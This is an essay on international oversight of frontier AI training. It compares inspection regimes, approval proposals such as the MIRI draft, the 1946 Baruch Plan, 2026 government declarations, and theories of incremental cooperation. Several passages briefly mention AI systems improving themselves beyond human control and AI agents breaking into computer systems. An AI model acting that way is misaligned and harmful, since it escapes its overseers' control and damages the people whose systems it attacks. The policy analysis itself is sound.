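Managed access would adapt fairly well to the physical part of inspecting an AI site. The host could cover screens and remove papers while inspectors counted servers, compared serial numbers with a registry and read the power meters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes that inspectors check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the site's reports of its computer use. Inspectors could do all of this without seeing the model weights.

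In a chemical plant, a machine can test a sample for listed substances and hide everything else about it. The host of an AI data center would find it harder to show whether the site was running forbidden work without revealing the work itself. Privacy-preserving chips are meant to make this possible for training runs, but they are not yet ready for runs of frontier size.

Short notice also matters more for AI inspections than for nuclear ones, because nuclear work leaves particles behind, while a training run may leave only digital records, which the host can delete or falsify. The finished weights would fit on a few disks. With a day's notice, a cheating developer could pause the run, save its progress and use the chips for ordinary customer requests until the inspectors left.

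Frequent unannounced visits would make it harder to hide a training run. If each visit fell on a random day of the year, four visits would give inspectors a 68% chance of being at the site during a 90-day run, and twelve would give them a 97% chance. These figures assume that inspectors could enter immediately and would recognise the run. If they had to wait the full 108 hours that the chemical convention allows for a challenge inspection, a developer would have more than four days to hide it.

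A treaty that let an international body inspect data centres would score high on obligation and exposure, medium on delegation and reversibility, and low on the final decision, because inspectors would report violations but could not stop a run. A state would therefore give up less sovereignty than under binding approval. If managed access kept exposure to medium, inspection would score the same as international monitoring of chips. The scores do not reflect the political difference between sending power readings abroad and letting foreign officials into a data centre.

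A right to refuse inspections, like the American one, would reduce the burden on sovereignty to medium and make the treaty easier for Congress to accept. China would almost certainly demand the same right, and each government could then refuse the inspections the other most wanted.

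## International approval of training runs

International approval would require a developer to get permission from outside its own country before training a large model. Nuclear and chemical inspectors report what they find, but they don't decide in advance what a state may build. No state has accepted such a requirement for AI. Governments came closest to a system like this in 1946, when they negotiated over atomic energy but failed to reach an agreement.

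### What an approval system contains

An approval system needs a rule about which training runs require permission. Ideally the rule would depend on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so most proposals use the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

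Any fixed threshold also becomes weaker as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^26 in a little over four years. Somebody must therefore be able to lower the threshold, which might require many more of a state's companies to get permits than when it signed.

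The developer then submits an application describing the planned run, its data and its security. Many proposals would also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set limit. Nuclear operators already prepare safety cases. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a model that does not exist yet. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe.

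An approval authority's decisions would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. Because the science is immature, an authority might have to refuse almost every application if it strictly required evidence of safety, and might approve almost all of them if it had to prove danger.

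An approval system also includes a rule for who votes and whether one member can block a run. It lets the authority stop an approved run if tests on the partly trained model reveal a dangerous ability. It also sets a penalty, which may fall on the developer, its government or both.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the new UN General Assembly created a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, prepare its position. The committee consulted a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority.

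The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a system in which governments ran their own atomic plants and inspectors watched for cheating. The experts thought that national rivalry would continue and inspectors would struggle to keep up. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies and run the plants that could make material for bombs. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. The Authority's plants would be spread across several countries, so if a government seized one, other states would have a clear warning and plants on their own territory.

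President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch offered the commission a plan that was based on the report and added explicit penalties. States would face swift punishment for offences such as running a dangerous project without a licence, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

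Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months of it taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The Soviet Union would have kept control of its own atomic industry, and the United States would have given up its bombs before any international body could check what other states were doing.

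Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when the commission's membership would change. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote settled little because the Soviet Union could still veto the report in the Security Council. Talks continued without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

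Some participants blamed Baruch's changes. In his memoir, *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson argued that the provisions on punishment added little and almost certainly ruined any chance of Soviet acceptance. But in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway doubts that any American plan, however well drafted, would have persuaded Stalin to give up the all-out bomb programme he had ordered in August 1945. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein holds both governments responsible because neither would take the risks the other required.

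Holloway's explanation seems strongest on whether Moscow would have signed, and Bernstein's on why Washington did not offer more. Even without the veto clause, foreigners would have run mines and plants on Soviet territory, under an authority in which Moscow expected to be outvoted. The order of the steps was also a serious obstacle, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb. Even if both had kept their promises, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build one.

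### Three current designs

Miotti and Wasil published detailed proposals for AI approval in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Taking control* left small training runs unregulated, regulated larger ones and recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP. They also proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as an international institution that would itself develop models above that limit. Such a consortium resembles the Atomic Development Authority more closely than a licensing office does.

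The table compares three later designs. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the first in November 2025. Scholefield and colleagues proposed the conditional treaty. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed the International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

| Part | MIRI draft agreement | Conditional AI safety treaty | International AI Agency |
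|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; a ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of existing models | A compute threshold that AI safety institutes would set; no figure | A threshold in national law, with 10^26 FLOP as the starting point |
| Evidence | All training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP | Audits of the model, security and management; possibly a safety case | A risk assessment, possibly in the form of a safety case |
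| Who decides | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | AI safety institutes | The national regulator |
| Who may refuse | Either country's inspectors | The institutes, but with no rule for disagreements | The national regulator |
| Power to halt | An international technical body can order a pause | The institutes judge the risk, and states enforce the pause | The national regulator |
| Breach | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, military force | No specific penalty | A halt and possible sanctions for the company; no imports of advanced chips for an uncertified state |

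### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban frontier training and require approval only for much smaller runs. The operator of the imaginary cluster described earlier, with 100,000 chips running at 40% utilisation, would need permission for any run longer than about four minutes, and a run would reach the banned size in about seven hours. The draft would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

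The equally strict chip rules would require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore avoid the approval process, but it would be impractical for them to train past the banned level. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because it would make small clusters more dangerous.

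The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from either could refuse a training run in any member state. Each would surrender the final decision over its own runs to the other. Other countries, such as France and Japan, would surrender that decision to both without getting an equal vote, unless they later joined the council.

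The penalties depend on the same two governments. The council can find a violation, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions and recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes. But its proactive decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, which Baruch had tried to prevent. The draft partly avoids the problem by letting any member take protective action on credible evidence of a forbidden project, which the council then reviews. If the two strongest members disagreed about a violation, one could lawfully bomb the other's data centre under the treaty and then block the council from criticising the attack.

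Leaving the agreement would also be very difficult. The draft has the usual "supreme interests" clause, with 12 months' notice, but a departing state would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them inoperable. Other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These conditions raise the score for reversibility from medium to high, compared with the earlier general example of binding approval.

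### The other two designs

The conditional treaty is less explicit about who gives up the final decision. AI safety institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. They would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they judged the risk too high, the member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it would need to include the United States and China.

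The proposal does not explain what would happen if the British institute wanted a pause and the American one did not. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognise each other's results, because only the institute in a developer's own country might get enough access and security clearance to test the model thoroughly. If so, the American institute would in practice judge American models, and states would give up much less sovereignty than the phrase "authority to pause development" suggests. China had no official AI safety institute when they wrote, although they cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

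Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would leave the decision to national governments from the start. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval, as some companies now do for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. If a company did not comply, the government could deny it the large stock of chips it needed. Under the Secure Chips Agreement described earlier, an importing country without the agency's certification could lose its chip supply, but it would not have to send each application abroad.

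### Whether a great power could accept a foreign veto

The strongest reason to expect states to reject international approval is that a frontier model may affect their military and economic power. A government that needs a rival's permission cannot be sure the rival will judge only the model's safety. Chinese inspectors might refuse an American run because it would help American industry, and American inspectors might do the same to China. Under a rule that lets either side refuse, inspectors could easily disguise such a refusal as caution.

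States have nevertheless accepted limits on their power. The MIRI draft cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. But those treaties set limits in advance, and neither superpower had to ask the other's permission before each test under that limit. They are therefore better precedents for an agreed ceiling on training runs than for case-by-case approval of runs below it.

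MIRI's team replies that an unrestrained race could harm a state far more than a shared limit would. They cite surveys and expert opinions that put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government should accept that risk. They concede that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed agreement, and that the agreement might leak sensitive information. Since a race threatens both countries, each might gain by giving up some freedom if the other did too.

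Whether this reply works depends heavily on how a government rates its chances of winning. Suppose it values a world with mutual limits at 100, winning the race at 150, losing it at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise an even chance of winning, the race is worth:

0.9 × (0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 40) = 85.5

This government should prefer the limits. A government that instead expects an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe should value the race at about 115 and reject the limits. It would accept them only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 22%.

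These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the value given to a catastrophe. If extinction counts as −1,000 instead of 0, racing is worth only about 15 to the confident government, and it should accept limits even at a 10% risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad and how likely a catastrophe would be, and partly about which country would win. The comparison also assumes that neither side can cheat undetected.

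The leading country has more to lose from a ceiling on training, but the follower may object to the terms. The MIRI draft would let countries keep using existing models, which would preserve part of the leader's advantage. China could complain, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that the rules would stop it from catching up while its rival kept what it already had.

The argument against approval is therefore convincing for governments that expect to win and think the danger is small, but it does not rule out such a treaty in principle. MIRI's team accepts that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and its proposal depends on leaders coming to see the risk very differently.

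### Keeping the decision national

Governments could avoid a foreign veto by adopting matching licensing laws. The United States and China might each require developers to get permission for training runs above the same threshold, ask for the same evidence and impose the same penalties, with each government judging its own companies. Both would give up very little sovereignty. But a government under pressure to win would be tempted to approve its leading developer's next run, and the other government would have to trust its judgement or spy on it.

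Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the organisation would check whether a state met international standards, and that certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments could license firms to train above a threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, and cloud providers could refuse service to firms without a licence.

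Civil aviation is partly similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but does not approve each flight. The US aviation regulator can separately restrict services by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. A country with poor oversight can therefore lose business without giving foreigners authority to run its airline industry.

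The table compares these substitutes with the MIRI draft for a state that hosts a frontier developer, again leaving out precision. It assumes that the certifying organisation examines national laws and regulators' records but not model weights.

| Dimension | Matching national licences | Certification of jurisdictions | Approval under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: the states coordinate without a treaty | Medium: a state may stay out, but members must restrict trade with it | High: the treaty binds members to seek permission |
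| Delegation | Low: no third party has a role | Medium: the organisation judges the national system | High: a technical body interprets the rules and can order a pause |
| Exposure | Low: each government sees only its own applications | Medium: outsiders see how the regulator makes decisions | High: foreign inspectors see the training code and data |
| Reversibility | Low: either state can change its law | Medium: a state can leave, but loses trade | High: a state that leaves must first give up its large chip clusters |
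| Final decision | Low: the state decides on each run | Low: the state still decides on each run | High: foreign inspectors can refuse a run |

Certification puts pressure on a state without giving outsiders a veto over its training runs. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. That is some reason to think certification could work. A government with no frontier developer might readily accept it to keep its access to foreign AI products.

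The United States and China would be much harder to discipline. If the organisation withdrew American certification, other members would have to restrict trade in the leading models and might lose services their companies used every day. Many would look for reasons to delay. The organisation might also certify a well-written law even though the regulator enforcing it approved every application. It could detect this only by examining individual decisions, which would increase exposure and bring the system closer to the international approval it was designed to avoid.

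### What the 2026 pacing proposals ask for

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They were mainly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them.

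The letter did not ask for an immediate halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI ability and prepare ways to verify them. Governments could do this without letting a foreign body approve any training run.

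In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected this step to be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

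As the two outlets describe them, none of these steps includes an international licence for training runs. Amodei did not want training to stop and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, likewise relies on domestic duties such as testing models, publishing risk reports and hiring independent evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) discussed principles for legislation.

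A voluntary plan leaves much of the decision with companies that profit from AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Common limits could protect that lead if they made it harder for other developers to catch up. Embedded evaluators would reduce the need to trust a company's own account, but they would need independence and some power to act on their findings.

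The plan also met political resistance in both the United States and China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. That suspicion is understandable because Amodei supports chip restrictions, so China would be asked to slow down while the United States continued to limit its supply of chips.

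## Three declarations that governments issued in autumn 2026

Political leaders published three texts on frontier AI in autumn 2026. Finland and Norway led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. France followed with the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued a call from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. None of them binds a government, but they still help test the ranking, because leaders had to choose which functions to ask for in public and how firmly.

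### What the leaders asked for

In their September declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

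The leaders did not explain who would make the "mandatory" tests compulsory. If each government did so under its own law, no state would give up any sovereignty. "Enable verification" could mean anything from comparing lists of chips to sending inspectors into a data centre. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the leaders also set no technical thresholds.

Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating models, and to better early warnings and notification of serious incidents, ABC Color reported. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, help independent experts evaluate their models and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.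 But the signatories agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Most of the Paris commitments therefore apply to companies or to governments acting at home. A state can protect whistleblowers and rewrite its liability law without disclosing anything to other countries. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

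In his speech, Guterres called on states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close of the summit the same day, he asked them only "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these measures into practice.

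The organisers did not aim for a treaty, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own ways of assessing and managing risk. On that reading, "oversight" would mostly mean national oversight. Low-income countries need this help, since Gill said they have six teams that can respond to incidents, compared with about 500 in high-income countries.

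The table arranges the requests roughly from the lowest sovereignty cost to the highest for a state that hosts a frontier developer.

| Function | September Call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | "Ensure" that all regions have scientific capacity | No separate commitment reported | No separate element |
| Shared test methods | "Develop and coordinate" common standards | Commit to a common framework | Begin discussions on common approaches |
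| Incident notification | "Strengthen" transparency, with shared reports | Commit to better warnings and notification | Not among the six elements, though Guterres wanted states to share lessons |
| Outside testing of models | Companies to accept "mandatory" tests before release | Developers commit to help independent experts | Begin discussions on independent evaluation |
| Verification, including monitoring and inspection | "Explore" an institution that could enable it | Study an unspecified cooperation mechanism | Begin discussions on oversight, with no overseer named |
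| Access to weights; approval of training runs | Not mentioned | None reported | Not among the six elements |

### How many governments signed

Press reports give different totals for the September Call, but most describe the same list. The Finnish president's office published 22 names at the launch. Two are Finland's president and prime minister, and one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, so 20 countries signed. This matches the office's own count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) and the count in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, which is Singapore, the EU and 19 others.

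A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission had joined the Call, the highest total published. Either another country had joined by then or the count included Finland twice.

The signatory totals for Paris are harder to reconcile. Six states signed at the launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. It relies on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

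Two weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. dpa-AFX did not name them, so the new signatories may include some of the governments that did not sign at first.

Several governments attended the Paris meeting but did not endorse the declaration at its launch. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the European Union had no official representative. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first endorsers, but A Haber and Al Bayan both list the same six states, which do not include Japan. Global News may have mistaken Japan's attendance for an endorsement.

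The Bridgetown call is different because Guterres addressed it to UN members and the press reports name no governments that signed it. It is better evidence of what the UN's leadership wants than of what states accept. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press for it.

### Where the five largest players stood

| State | September Call | Paris Call |
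|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Bessent attended, but the government did not sign |
| China | Did not sign | Not among the reported participants and did not sign |
| Britain | Did not sign | Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended remotely; not on the launch list |
| France | Did not sign | Hosted the meeting and signed |
| Japan | Did not sign | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi attended; not on the launch list |

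On Bridgetown, the reports record a position only for France, whose president sent a video message. They give none for the other four.

The day after the September launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Yet in the same week his administration announced its incident channel with China. The September leaders had also asked for shared reporting of incidents, so the administration was apparently willing to accept shared reporting, but not through a multilateral body.

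France and Britain probably had other reasons for staying out of the September Call, and may have preferred leading an initiative to joining someone else's. France produced a similar text seven weeks later. In the week of the launch, Burnham had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Japan's hesitation may have more to do with sovereignty. After the Paris meeting, Takaichi supported closer technical exchanges but, according to Libnanews, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

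### Whether support falls as the functions become more intrusive

Governments do not seem to avoid intrusive functions as a rule, because the number of signatures does not fall as the requests become more intrusive. The September Call is the only one of the three declarations that openly mentions verification, yet it had 20 countries at its launch, while the milder Paris Call had six. Even Macron's later figure of 18 leaders for the Paris Call is lower.

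The declarations' verbs match the ranking more closely. In Paris the signatories committed to common test methods and incident warnings but would only study a new international mechanism. The September leaders asked governments to "develop" standards and UN members to "explore" an institution for verification. Nobody committed to verification in either text, and a government gives up almost nothing by exploring it, which helps explain why 20 countries could agree to do so. The Bridgetown declaration uses an equally weak verb for every element, so its wording doesn't distinguish between them.

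Outside testing of models does not fit the pattern. A state that hosts a frontier developer gives up more sovereignty by accepting it than by agreeing on test methods, yet the September leaders used their strongest word, "mandatory", for testing, probably because other countries would give up the most. Mandatory tests would mostly expose models from the United States and China, which were not among the countries asking for them, while Norway and Kenya have none to submit. In the same month, the White House reportedly asked two American developers to keep new models from British testers.

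The verbs could also reflect how ready each function is. Governments already have a network that compares test methods, so they can commit to more of the same work, but no existing institution could verify anything about frontier AI, so they can only explore creating one. This explanation fits the texts nearly as well, but it is weaker on what the leaders left out. They could have offered to explore a registry of chips or a licence for large training runs without giving up more than they did by offering to explore verification in general. They may have kept the wording vague because naming a specific intrusive function would have lost them signatures.

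### Why the signatures are weak evidence

Five of the Paris Call's six original states, all but France, had already signed the September Call, so it is not an independent test of the pattern. Three texts would be a small sample even if different governments had written each one. All three also come from a single autumn in which AI agents had repeatedly broken into real computer systems, and the same leaders might have agreed to less in a calmer year.

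Most signatories also had little to lose. Canada is a partial exception, because it signed both texts and has Cohere, a borderline frontier developer in which the government plans to invest $1.6 billion. But it is unclear from Canada's signature how it would respond if an inspector wanted access to Cohere. Karadeglija reported that when AI minister Evan Solomon was asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation.

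Signing a voluntary text is also poor evidence that a government will act. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris Call but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, likewise thought it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

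In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, criticises the September Call more sharply. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that companies could carry on in the meantime. He says the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing the EU's existing rules and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. This would require no transfer of sovereignty, but it would help a country like Kenya only if the EU and the United States chose to enforce their laws in ways that also protected people there.

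### Turning a voluntary text into a condition of sale

Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. The text would stay voluntary in form, much as international food standards were before a trade agreement gave them legal weight, but a developer that refused would lose customers. A government that signed the Call because it was harmless might then find that its companies' exports depended on it.

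Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something similar for small states. Noroeste reports that she said yes when asked whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have an off switch for foreign models in an emergency. She spoke of making it a condition of sale. Barbados would give up nothing and would gain a power that only the developer and its home government now have. The exporting country would lose some sovereignty, because it would have to accept that a foreign government could cut off its company's product. The loss would be small in law, since any country can already ban a product on its own territory. However, a country with a small market may struggle to make a large developer accept the condition.

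### The G20 in 2026 and 2027

The United States hosts the G20 summit in December 2026. After Trump's speech in September, governments are unlikely to commit to a new international institution there, though a statement on incident reporting or testing would be easier to reconcile with his position.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. He has warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human direction. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that he wants developers to be open about the risks they find and independent experts to test the most advanced models. He has asked Britain's AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and set up a ministerial committee on AI, which he will chair. Mark Carney, Canada's prime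 minister, welcomed the initiative.

These plans are near the lower end of the scale. Britain would help write the standards and lend its specialists, and the reported proposals would not verify what states themselves do. The G20 would still be a harder test than any of the three declarations. Its members include all six large AI powers that Stanciuc named as having not signed in September (the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India). G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could insist on removing even a promise to explore verification.

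## Whether modest functions lead to intrusive ones

Plans like Britain's for the G20 would matter more if they led to stronger oversight. Governments that start by comparing test methods might later accept each other's results, and eventually each other's inspectors. Or they might go no further, having agreed to the comparison because it requires them to give up very little. Political scientists have debated versions of this question for decades, mostly with trade, arms control and pollution in mind.

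### How one function could lead to another

A modest function can give governments the shared measure they need to write a rule. No treaty could ban models above some level of hacking ability until its members agreed how to measure it. Joint work also lets officials find out whose results they can trust. A permanent body hires staff and gains supporters, many of whom will want it to do more. Each agreement also sets a precedent, so diplomats can present the next one as an extension of what governments already do.

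Much of this reasoning goes back to Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Haas argued that governments could not easily integrate one industry and leave the rest alone. Common rules for coal and steel, for example, would work badly unless the members also coordinated transport. He called this "spillover". *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) explains that Haas also expected the Community's own staff to push for wider powers and help governments find compromises. Haas's colleague Leon Lindberg stressed the working groups that brought thousands of national officials into regular contact.

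Some AI oversight functions are linked in the way Haas described. A chip registry creates pressure for inspections, and an incident channel creates pressure for domestic reporting rules. But a government can also relieve such pressure by giving up the registry.

Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. He predicted a European political community within the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition period. In 1965 and 1966 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, paralysed the Community by boycotting its meetings, and by the mid-1970s Haas had called his own theory obsolete. It regained support when European integration sped up again in the mid-1980s, but later versions add conditions. According to Niemann and Schmitter, governments have to find the pressure to take the next step compelling, which is more likely if they care a lot about the original goal and cannot reach it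 otherwise. The theory also assumes fairly developed economies and democratic governments, so it may apply better to Britain and the United States than to the United States and China.

Schmitter, a former student of Haas, named some of the other possible outcomes. In "spill-around", governments create additional specialised bodies and keep control of them all. In "build-up", they give an existing body more authority over the same subject. In "muddle-about", they try to keep cooperating without changing the institutions. In "spill-back", they retreat from earlier commitments.

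Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, make a more cautious version of the claim. They argue that states are often unsure about the problem, their partners and the reaction at home, so they commit only as far as seems sensible at the time, learn from the experience and commit to more when they are ready. States can start with weak content, few members or a non-binding text, and later strengthen the content, add members or make the text binding. Occasionally they jump straight to strong cooperation, which Abbott and Snidal call a "big bang". On this account a small step is partly a test of the partner, so a government could also learn from it not to take a larger one.

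### Why good compliance may prove little

By the 1990s many scholars had noticed that states usually keep their international agreements even when nobody punishes violations. Some concluded that better information, technical help and ways to settle disputes mattered more than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign agreements that require little of them.

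"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" compares judging treaties by compliance alone to judging two school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier music. The paper measures a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A perfect record on shallow agreements doesn't show that the same states would comply with a deep one.

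Their argument also has a mathematical part. Suppose that states respond to a violation by suspending cooperation for T periods, and that each state values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Cheating does not pay as long as:

gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of cooperation per period × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

Downs and colleagues assume that states value each period's benefit at 95% of the previous period's (δ = 0.95). Suspending a treaty for two periods then deters cheating that would gain a state up to about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period, and suspending it permanently deters gains of up to 19 times that benefit. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows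 faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts deepen.

A limit on frontier training could be harder to enforce than a tariff treaty. The threat that other states will suspend their own commitments deters only a state that will still need their cooperation after it has cheated. If a government thought one secret training run would put it permanently ahead, it might not care whether its rivals then resumed training.

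The historical evidence partly supports this argument. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in environmental agreements. The correlation does not show whether depth led to enforcement or enforcement led to depth, and any measure of depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without the agreement.

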